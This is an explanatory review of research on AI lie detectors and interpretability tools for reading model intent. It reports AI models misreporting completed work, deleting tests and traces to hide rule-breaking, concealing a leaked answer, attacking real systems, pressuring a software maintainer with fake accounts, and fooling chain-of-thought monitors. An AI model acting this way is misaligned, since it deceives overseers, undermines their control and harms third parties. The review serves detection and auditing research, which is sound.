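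Luikham thus found a much smaller loss than Cooney and colleagues did, most likely because nobody had trained this model to lie and its prompt contained both the true fact and the reason for hiding it. The labels may also have affected the result. Another model judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive, and a person who checked 120 of its ratings agreed with 82–85% of them. The probe also succeeded only at telling deception from honesty. When a version trained on instructed lies had to name the kind of deception, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

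### Different kinds of lie

The main collection of lies for testing detectors is Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four models. The paper reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions have a balanced accuracy near chance on most of these datasets when the threshold allows 1% false alarms on ordinary answers.

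Their AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B are uneven. The layer 20 probe comes from the benchmark, and the layer 40 probe, at the middle of the model, is Al Zami and colleagues' version of it.

| What the model does | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince a user of something false about itself | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| States false facts on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hides insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
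| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Moving from layer 20 to layer 40 makes the detector much better at catching denials of hazardous knowledge but much worse at catching insider trading, so someone would have to know what kind of lie to expect before choosing a layer.

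Even the 0.94 overstates how well the probe detects lies. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged none of the 139 lies. Wording could also explain most of its ranking of lies above honest answers. Of the lies, 125 denied knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.92 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest answers that both consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC fell to 0.78, while randomly chosen directions reached up to 0.73. They also built several detectors without labelled lies. With the threshold set to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

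Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in a model from the French company Mistral. Nearly all their probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge. But probes trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half scored 0.75 to 1.00. The activations therefore differ between lies and honest answers in each dataset, although, as with the denials above, the difference may only reflect the wording. They also compared training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. None of the three was best everywhere, and a mixture of them was never the best choice.

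If no single probe works on every kind of lie, researchers could use a different probe for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues tried this on ten datasets with a small Google model. The standard intent probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Using the best-matched probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose those probes after seeing the results. The largest gain was on a test that pressured the model to deny known facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

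Cooney and colleagues trained intent probes on this wider range of instructions and saw no overall benefit on their trivia lies. The median score fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5. These two models are closely related and the same size, so differences between individual models must explain part of the disagreement between studies.

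### Changing the conditions

Probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to the kind of lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared the characters' answers with true answers the models gave as ordinary assistants. Most earlier probes scored well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the false answers always followed a character prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

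Von Klinski and colleagues then inserted both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. The AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and that of the intent probe from 0.862 to 0.438, which means both tended to score true answers as more deceptive than false ones. This is more serious than failing to flag the flat-earther's claims as lies, which would not necessarily be a mistake. It is debatable whether a model that openly plays a flat-earther is lying, and the researchers had to define a lie as anything that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

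Another test by von Klinski and colleagues suggests why. They asked simple sums and required the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to score the correct answer as the lie. The probes had apparently learned to detect broken instructions, which often accompany false statements in their training data. The researchers then added training examples in which following the instructions meant giving a false answer. The resulting probe scored 0.976 on the shared character prompts, the best of any they tested.

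Writing style can have the same effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced probes on 27-billion-weight models to chance, and training on varied styles restored almost perfect detection. These failures can be fixed once someone has found them. But on Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for misleading cues almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the shared character prompts. They don't know what else was misleading it.

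### Agents that misreport their work

People increasingly give models whole tasks to carry out with software tools, then rely on the models' reports of what they did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks, each with a built-in source of pressure. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clear out an email account, ran into a usage limit, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted everything. An AI judge compared the reports with the record of each run and found deception in zero to about a quarter of runs, depending on the model.

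Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe to detect false claims of this kind. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These rates are per turn, however, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a 5% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of honest runs of that length. The turns probably aren't independent, so the true figure may be lower, but it would still be far above 5%.

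Zhang and colleagues also fed the finished transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations instead of those of the model that wrote the report. Their result shows that a probe on a second model can often detect a false report when that model has the record, but it doesn't show that the deceiving model's internal states differed when it deceived.

### How much comes from the text alone?

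Other results also suggest that lie detectors can do well using only the text. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector for a set of models that included many fine-tuned to lie. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the public leaderboard with a small judge model and no access to internals. Adding internal signals raised this to 0.945, and balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.890. Most of the added signal came from showing the suspect model its own conversation, asking whether its reply had been honest, and recording how strongly it favoured "no", rather than from a probe. All five probes the group examined afterwards scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset.

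Judge models can tell lies from honest replies surprisingly well even when the wording is identical. EleutherAI took 60 questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same apology for not knowing the answer. Judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether the judge model could itself answer the question gave about 0.82, because models trained on similar text tend to know similar things. This evidence is circumstantial, since it only indicates whether the model was likely to know the answer. It is about as accurate as Al Zami and colleagues' probe, which achieved 0.78 on identical denials, though on different questions and a different model.

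The competition's results conflict with the Institute's in one respect. The "did you lie?" probe was the best of the Institute's activation-based detectors on trained lies, but the competition organisers' version averaged an AUROC of only 0.565, below the simpler probe's 0.644. Al Zami and colleagues later tested a similar simple probe on eight of the competition's ten hidden datasets, where it averaged 0.784, enough to have placed fifth among 30 entries. Those datasets contained different lies from the leaderboard's, so the simple probes' two scores don't contradict each other, but they show how much a detector's ranking depends on the test.

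Some of the disagreement also comes from how answers are labelled. The competition took its definition of a lie from Liars' Bench. EleutherAI objects that Liars' Bench counts an answer as deceptive even when it would fool nobody, such as one that announces it is going to be deceptive and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the Liars' Bench dataset of wrong answers to hazardous questions, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. An AUROC of 0.41 on that dataset is therefore weak evidence about the probe. But random labelling errors push an AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a score of 0.12, and reversals that large must come from the probes and the lies.

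### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of many tools for auditing a model, which requires only moderate accuracy. A detector could serve this purpose even if it responded to something that accompanies lying, such as misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that a detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a particular hidden goal.

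Across these studies, probes distinguish instructed lies from honest answers well when the test resembles their training, but often fail when it doesn't. For the strong hope to hold, probes must work on lies unlike those they were trained on, because nobody has examples of the lies that matter most. The Institute's study did not test any detector against a model trained to evade it, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which some activation monitors became highly vulnerable once a model was rewarded for evading them. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

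There is better evidence for the weak hope. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies scores a lie higher than an honest answer three times out of four, which would help an auditor decide which of several thousand transcripts to read first. When a model writes out its reasoning, a judge that reads it currently does this better than a probe. Probes can add the most when there is no written reasoning, or when the reasoning leaves out what the model is hiding, but so far researchers have tested them much less thoroughly on reasoning with such omissions.

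## Can internal states show what a model is trying to do?

A lie detector tests one statement at a time, but a model's aim usually becomes apparent over many steps, each of which can look innocent on its own. A model can also pursue an aim without lying, just as a financial adviser can steer clients towards one fund without telling them anything false. When a model carries out a long task with software tools, much of its output is code and commands, which are neither true nor false. Researchers therefore look at what the model does and which internal states accompany each step to find out what it is trying to do.

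### A workaround that removed its own traces

Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of partners in April 2026. The model's safety report, *System Card* (2026), describes an episode in which Anthropic staff were using an early version. The model needed to edit files it lacked permission to change. After a long search, it found a way to edit them with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the workaround to delete itself after running, and explained in a code comment that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean.

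The explanation is plausible, since programmers do compare versions of a file and leftover lines make that harder. But Anthropic's researchers had also recorded the model's activations, which they examined with a sparse autoencoder and a verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words. Features associated with backdoors and malware were active while the model planned the workaround. Features for strategic manipulation became active as it ran the clean-up commands, and the verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

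Someone with only the transcript could see that the model got round a restriction, called its own approach "sneaky", and erased the evidence. They couldn't be sure why it erased the evidence, because a programmer who only wanted to tidy up would also delete the leftover code and might write the same comment. Still, someone who has just broken a rule has something to hide, so the reader would have good reason to suspect concealment without seeing any activations.

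The readings support that suspicion, but probably less strongly than their wording suggests. A verbalizer can recover much of the preceding text from an activation, and here that text shows a model breaking a rule and then erasing the evidence. Almost anyone reading it would call this a clean-up to avoid detection, so the verbalizer may have been describing how the actions looked rather than why the model took them. Researchers could check this by taking readings while a model deletes similar leftovers after an authorised change. If the same features and phrases appeared, they would be weak evidence of concealment. The system card reports no such comparison for this episode, nor any attempt to suppress the features and see whether the model would then have left its traces in place.

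In the other cover-up that Anthropic examined, the transcript was enough to reveal what the model did. The model was told not to read some database records that held the answer to its task, but a search it had written too broadly returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without mentioning the leak and widened the margin of error around it, reasoning openly that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The readings of its internal states were more useful for judging whether the leak was an accident. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that it was.

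An inactive feature is weak evidence, however, because the autoencoder may never have learned the relevant feature. In another case from training, the model broke a test while fixing other code, deleted the test file, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about being graded. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no feature for grading was active. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that its sparse autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but according to the system prompt, most of the model's reward depended on passing tests, so a reader of the transcript could have guessed that grading mattered.

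Anthropic selected all of these examples. Cover-ups were rare, the researchers examined only two, and they have not seen this behaviour in the final version of the model. They also searched training transcripts on a larger scale, flagging those where a chosen feature was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. A Claude-based system sorted the results into groups. The researchers dropped the groups where a feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction, and read the most worrying of the rest. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it favours cases where the readings and the behaviour both look bad, so we can't tell from the published examples how often the same features are active when nothing is wrong.

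### Finding a motive that researchers planted

Measuring how often auditors identify a model's aim correctly requires a model whose aim is already known. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden motive and another group tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the objective. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

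The winning teams combined several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the internal readings contributed. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools the winners used had worked by helping them trace the odd behaviour to the training data responsible. That is a serious limitation, because the data behind a real model's hidden aim might be extremely rare, or there might be no particular data behind it.

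In the 2026 version, auditors did not have the training data. They examined a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An audit counted as a success only if it identified that motive. Auditors succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

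This is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditors still failed more than five times out of six. If repeated audits succeeded independently 12% of the time, ten of them would include a correct answer 72% of the time, but the auditor wouldn't know which answer, if any, was correct. Someone would have to work out what behaviour each proposed motive predicts and test whether the model behaves that way. So the autoencoders are currently better at suggesting motives than at establishing them.

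The planted motive may also have been unusually easy or unusually hard to find. It produced dozens of visible symptoms for auditors to investigate, whereas a model hiding a real aim might produce very few. But most people wouldn't guess that a fondness for chocolate and a request for tips had the same cause. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously.

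### Suspecting a test without saying so

Developers infer much of what they believe about a model's aims from its behaviour in tests. If the model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, but they could also suspect this without writing it. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds out something it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs where Claude neither blackmailed the engineer nor mentioned a test, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

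Anthropic then counted such phrases more widely. The verbalizer's descriptions indicated awareness of a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of coding ability. The figure was below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. It was 16% in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned a test.

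Anthropic examined automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another AI system puts the model through a range of scenarios. It excluded scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% contained no sign that the model suspected a test, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The other 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken. In the company's own coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such awareness.

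The 7.6% is a share of turns and the 26% is a share of whole problems, so comparing them doesn't show that Mythos Preview was less suspicious. Unspoken awareness appeared somewhere in nearly 29% of the audit conversations, counting separately each conversation that the model saw as separate.

The contrast between tests and real use is more informative than any single percentage, because a verbalizer that invented suspicion at random would do so in both. But Šekrst and Geld's objection applies here too. Benchmark problems look different from ordinary requests, so the verbalizer may be responding only to text that looks artificial. Anthropic adds that real conversations with higher stakes than a coding session might produce more false signs of suspicion.

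To help settle this, Anthropic built a second tool, a probe derived from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that the situation was a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions. So at least one of the two tools must be inaccurate, or they respond to different things.

Anthropic puts more trust in transcripts that both tools flagged, and describes four of them. In one, the system prompt told the model to work paid product placements into cooking advice without telling the user. The model's replies gave no sign of suspicion, but the verbalizer's output mentioned "Meta-evaluation context about advertising integrity". Agreement between two noisy tools is stronger evidence than a flag from either alone. But because both tools flagged all four transcripts, these examples don't show which tool to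 trust when only one flags a transcript.

Steering tests more directly whether the suspicion affects the model's behaviour. On an early version of the model, Anthropic suppressed three directions associated with being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour in the audits increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help users with harmful requests. Suppressing random directions had a smaller effect or no statistically significant one. So some of the model's good behaviour in tests probably did depend on an internal state related to testing, which would have been very hard to establish from the transcripts. The effect on deception was slight, and even with the directions suppressed, the audits' grader scored no transcript above 4 out of 10 on it.

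### Cheating on tasks

Models often learn to get a high score on a task without doing what the person who set it wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports it in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, for three leading models with publicly available weights. Its definition is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory when the instructions ask the model to solve the problem itself.

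Goodfire's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that accompanies this behaviour. They calculated it as a difference between average activations on simple invented coding examples. To check that it wasn't a quirk of those examples, they looked for the passages of ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described an image-processing program that secretly stored information it would need later. Neither passage resembles a coding exercise, so the direction apparently responds to gaming a measure in general.

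Goodfire reports that probes for this signal catch cheating that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they also work well outside their training data. A developer could use them to pause a training run or to find tasks that reward cheating. For those purposes, it doesn't matter much whether the signal is a motive or only correlates with cheating.

The signal is also strong when a model reads about somebody else's cheating, which matters for the claim in the title that models know what they are doing. During a task, a strong signal might mean that the model has classified its own behaviour as cheating, or only that the situation resembles texts about cheating that it saw in training. The first possibility is closer to what people mean by knowing, but even then that knowledge might have played no part in the model's decision to cheat.

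### Why an active feature is not yet a motive

One of Anthropic's steering experiments shows that an active feature can be misleading. In a coding session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a task and began searching for them in places it should have left alone. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. If that feature had been causing the search, strengthening it should have made the search more common. Instead, the search became much rarer, often because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

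Weakening the feature also made the search less common, but for a different reason. The model no longer considered the risky route and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, strengthening the feature moderately made misbehaviour more frequent, and strengthening it further led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. On this account, moderate strengthening makes the model more likely to think of the act, and the disapproval prevails only when the feature is strengthened further. If so, the feature can be active both in a model that is about to break a rule and in one that is about to refuse, and an observer can't tell which from its activity alone.

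Anthropic ran similar experiments on unauthorised destructive actions, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. Here the directions that affected behaviour had little to do with harm. Adding directions associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model reason less before acting and made destructive actions more common. Directions for frustration, paranoia, caution or analytical thinking had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, the positive directions also tended to be stronger just before a destructive action than before the model paused to think. Someone looking for a malicious aim in these cases might well have found none, and the problem is better described as the model hurrying to finish its work.

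Two tools can also suggest different motives for the same act. In another session, an automated safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this. But the verbalizer's description of the moment when the check first blocked the model included the words "deferring the flag to the user is the right call".

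Anthropic reconciles the features with the description by suggesting that the features tracked the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. That is reasonable, but it is the researchers' interpretation, not the output of either tool. The model would look furtive if a report mentioned only the features, and well-meaning if it quoted only the description.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

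In the summer of 2026, investigators had to judge what a model had believed when it attacked real systems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It kept writing in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation.

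In July, Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then its researchers had also questioned the model at many points in the transcript, rerun it from saved points with altered evidence, and read its activations.

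The most persuasive evidence came from the questions and reruns. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but it interpreted the same evidence differently once it was committed to a plan. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27%, up from 13%).

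The researchers then tested whether the model attacked because it believed nothing was real. They reran the exercise from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and made the surroundings look more real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them. If the belief had caused the attack, that much doubt should have made the model act outside the exercise less often.

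The belief may still have been sincere. A model that writes that a target might be real may consider this unlikely. In reruns, an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. This pattern suggests that the model was mainly trying to continue what it had started.

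The internal readings supported the same conclusion, though less clearly. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the verbalizer's description indicated that something was real, although the model's own words nearby did not. Another tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

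There are innocent explanations for the 19%. According to one description, the model had confirmed that "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded", referring to a payment form. "Real" could mean that the page belonged to Stripe, or only that a working page had loaded instead of an error. The verbalizer, itself a modified copy of the model, may also have made its own judgement, as the fresh copies of Mythos 5 did when they saw only the evidence. The equivalent rate for sessions in which the environment really was simulated would help to interpret the 19%, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

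The verbalizer sometimes invents details, so the researchers used a stricter rule when looking for signs that the model was rationalising its answers to questions. They generated five sets of descriptions for each answer and counted the answer only if at least three sets each contained ten or more tokens with such signs. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, 103 (about 4%) met the rule. Repetition reduces random errors, but all five sets came from the same verbalizer and would share any systematic error. Anthropic also points out that the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text.

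The readings distinguished better between answers from another model in the incidents, an unreleased research model that broke into unrelated companies' systems. Signs of rationalisation met the same rule in 10 of the 210 answers where the model said it would not attack real targets and then carried on. They did not reliably meet it in any answer where the model admitted that the targets were real and chose to stop. Apart from one point in the original transcript, Anthropic found no sign in the model's activations that it secretly doubted it was in a simulation while it worked.

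Anthropic concludes that the readings are weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, and are inconclusive on their own. Its researchers trust the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. This is slightly worrying, because taking the chain of thought at face value produced the mistaken explanation in July. The chain of thought also misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read it, the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident.

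The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* stated that investigators could not yet be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real.

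AISI (2026) announced the results of a fuller investigation on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation, which relied on the chain of thought, direct questions and simulated reruns. The methods it describes do not include reading activations. In the reruns, the investigators edited the summary of earlier work from which the model continued its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

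After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every rerun. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. It also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably directed at completing the task.

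The model may not have considered the question of harm until it was asked, so the gap between its answers and its actions does not necessarily mean that it acted against a belief it held at the time. Across the models tested, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that both the reasoning and the answers come from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them.

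The researchers had a similar difficulty with newer Claude models. In 100 simulated scenarios, these models attacked less often but more often reasoned that they might be in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better aims and how much from recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of these runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. It may have suspected this all along, or worked it out only when asked. Readings of its internal states during the task could help to show which, but for Mythos Preview, the two tools that Anthropic used to detect such suspicion agreed only weakly.

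## Does a reading show what the model believes, and what can it miss?

Whether Mythos 5 lied about being in a simulation depends on what it believed at the time. Most research on lie detectors counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. Suppose a model tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together, and they aren't. By this definition, the model lied only if it believed the drugs were unsafe together. It may instead have had the facts wrong, or had no view and produced a phrase that often follows such questions. A lie detector therefore has to find a belief that contradicts the statement, but a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and it isn't obvious what in that list would count as a belief.

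### What would make an internal state a belief?

Some critics think language models have no beliefs to find. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) discusses two versions of this view. Emily Bender and colleagues call language models stochastic parrots, and Murray Shanahan compares a model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge but doesn't believe anything. Both argue that a model only predicts which words come next. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that tracking the truth often helps with other tasks. For example, a model that keeps track of which characters in a detective novel are dead will predict the next page better. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

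In their own experiments, they trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta. The probes classified 81–83% of statements about science correctly, but on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%. Anyone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should reject the negated statement, so the probes had probably learned something other than what the model believed.

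They also rebuilt contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels by requiring the probabilities it assigns to a statement and to that statement's negation to add up to 1. The new probes met this requirement almost perfectly but classified only 50–57% of statements correctly. At two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect negation, with average scores of at least 0.97 for sentences without a "not" and at most 0.04 for sentences with one.

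Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no consistency requirement can single out truth. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

because the second claim is the denial of the first. If P is "most people believe this", then a probe that tracks whether a statement is both true and widely believed can be just as consistent as one that tracks truth.

Training a probe on labeled statements doesn't ensure that it learns to detect truth, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is uncontroversial. True statements of that kind also tend to be in textbooks, easy to check online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that had learned one of these properties instead of truth would still do well in testing. It might then fail on disputed questions, where novices most need help, such as whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment.

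Researchers have since trained probes on negated statements too, which deals with the simplest of these failures. But even a probe that always gave the right answer might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster is always right, by doing the opposite of what the uncle advises. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, since he buys shares based on quite different ones. Similarly, a probe might extract correct answers from activations that the model never uses as answers.

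A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets out four criteria. A belief-like state should be accurate, meaning mostly right about things the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't endorse both a statement and its negation. It should be uniform, so that the same kind of state represents belief on every topic, instead of one for cities and another for chemistry. And the model should use the state in producing its output. No single criterion is enough, since the negation-spotting probes were coherent without being accurate, and the forecaster was accurate without describing anything the uncle used.

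### Two tests for a truth probe

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to read a model's propositional attitudes, which include much more than beliefs. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a claim, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain, or merely supposing that it will. Chalmers points out that finding the right concepts in a model doesn't reveal its attitude. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we find the complete claim, the model might believe it, want it to be true, or only be considering it.

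Chalmers's long-term aim is to produce a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Nobody can yet produce such a log for a large language model, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. The work doesn't require settling whether models have minds. A thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal in some thin sense, and Chalmers thinks states of this general type are enough to explain and predict what a system does.

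Chalmers draws two tests for what an internal state represents from philosophical theories of mental content. The information test is based on what the state correlates with, and the use test is based on what it leads the system to do. Kenneth Li and colleagues applied both to a network trained to play the board game Othello. Using probes, they could identify from the network's activations whether a given square held a black or a white tile. They then altered the activations so that a black tile would read as white, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

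A truth probe passes the information test only if its score follows what the model takes to be true, even where the model is wrong. The model's mistakes are therefore the most revealing cases. If a model consistently says, with no reason to lie, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for its beliefs should score that sentence as true. A probe that scored it as false might be a good fact-checker, but it would not be measuring the model's beliefs.

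The model may also have no view on a statement, but a probe with only two possible results will still classify it as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore proposes a probe that can also classify a statement as neither.

Researchers can apply the use test by steering the model along the probe's direction. Getting it to answer "false" instead of "true" would be weak evidence, since the direction might control only the choice of word. A belief should also affect other answers that depend on it. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if it believed the tower was there. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit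 had changed something narrower than a normal belief.

A truth probe that passed both tests would still reveal nothing about the model's goals. To train a similar probe for goals, researchers would need examples of models whose goals they already knew, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to train one without them. Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that what an internal state means depends partly on things outside the system, including its history, so the activations alone may not be enough to determine its meaning.

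A probe could also miss a belief that the model has. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a looser standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system believes something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, a belief doesn't need its own internal state. A chess program that chooses each move through a general search may often play a particular kind of attack even though no part of the program represents that attack. If some of a model's beliefs are like that, a probe could fail to find them even when the model's behaviour leaves little doubt that it has them.

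### How can researchers know that a test model is lying?

To measure how many lies a detector catches, researchers need statements they already know to be lies. They have to establish that the model believed the opposite when it made each statement, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the shortage of such examples the main obstacle to progress. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that anyone who builds a lying model for a test has to prove that it is lying, and so can include only lies that some method can expose. If a model hid its belief in every setting, nobody would know to label its statements as lies.

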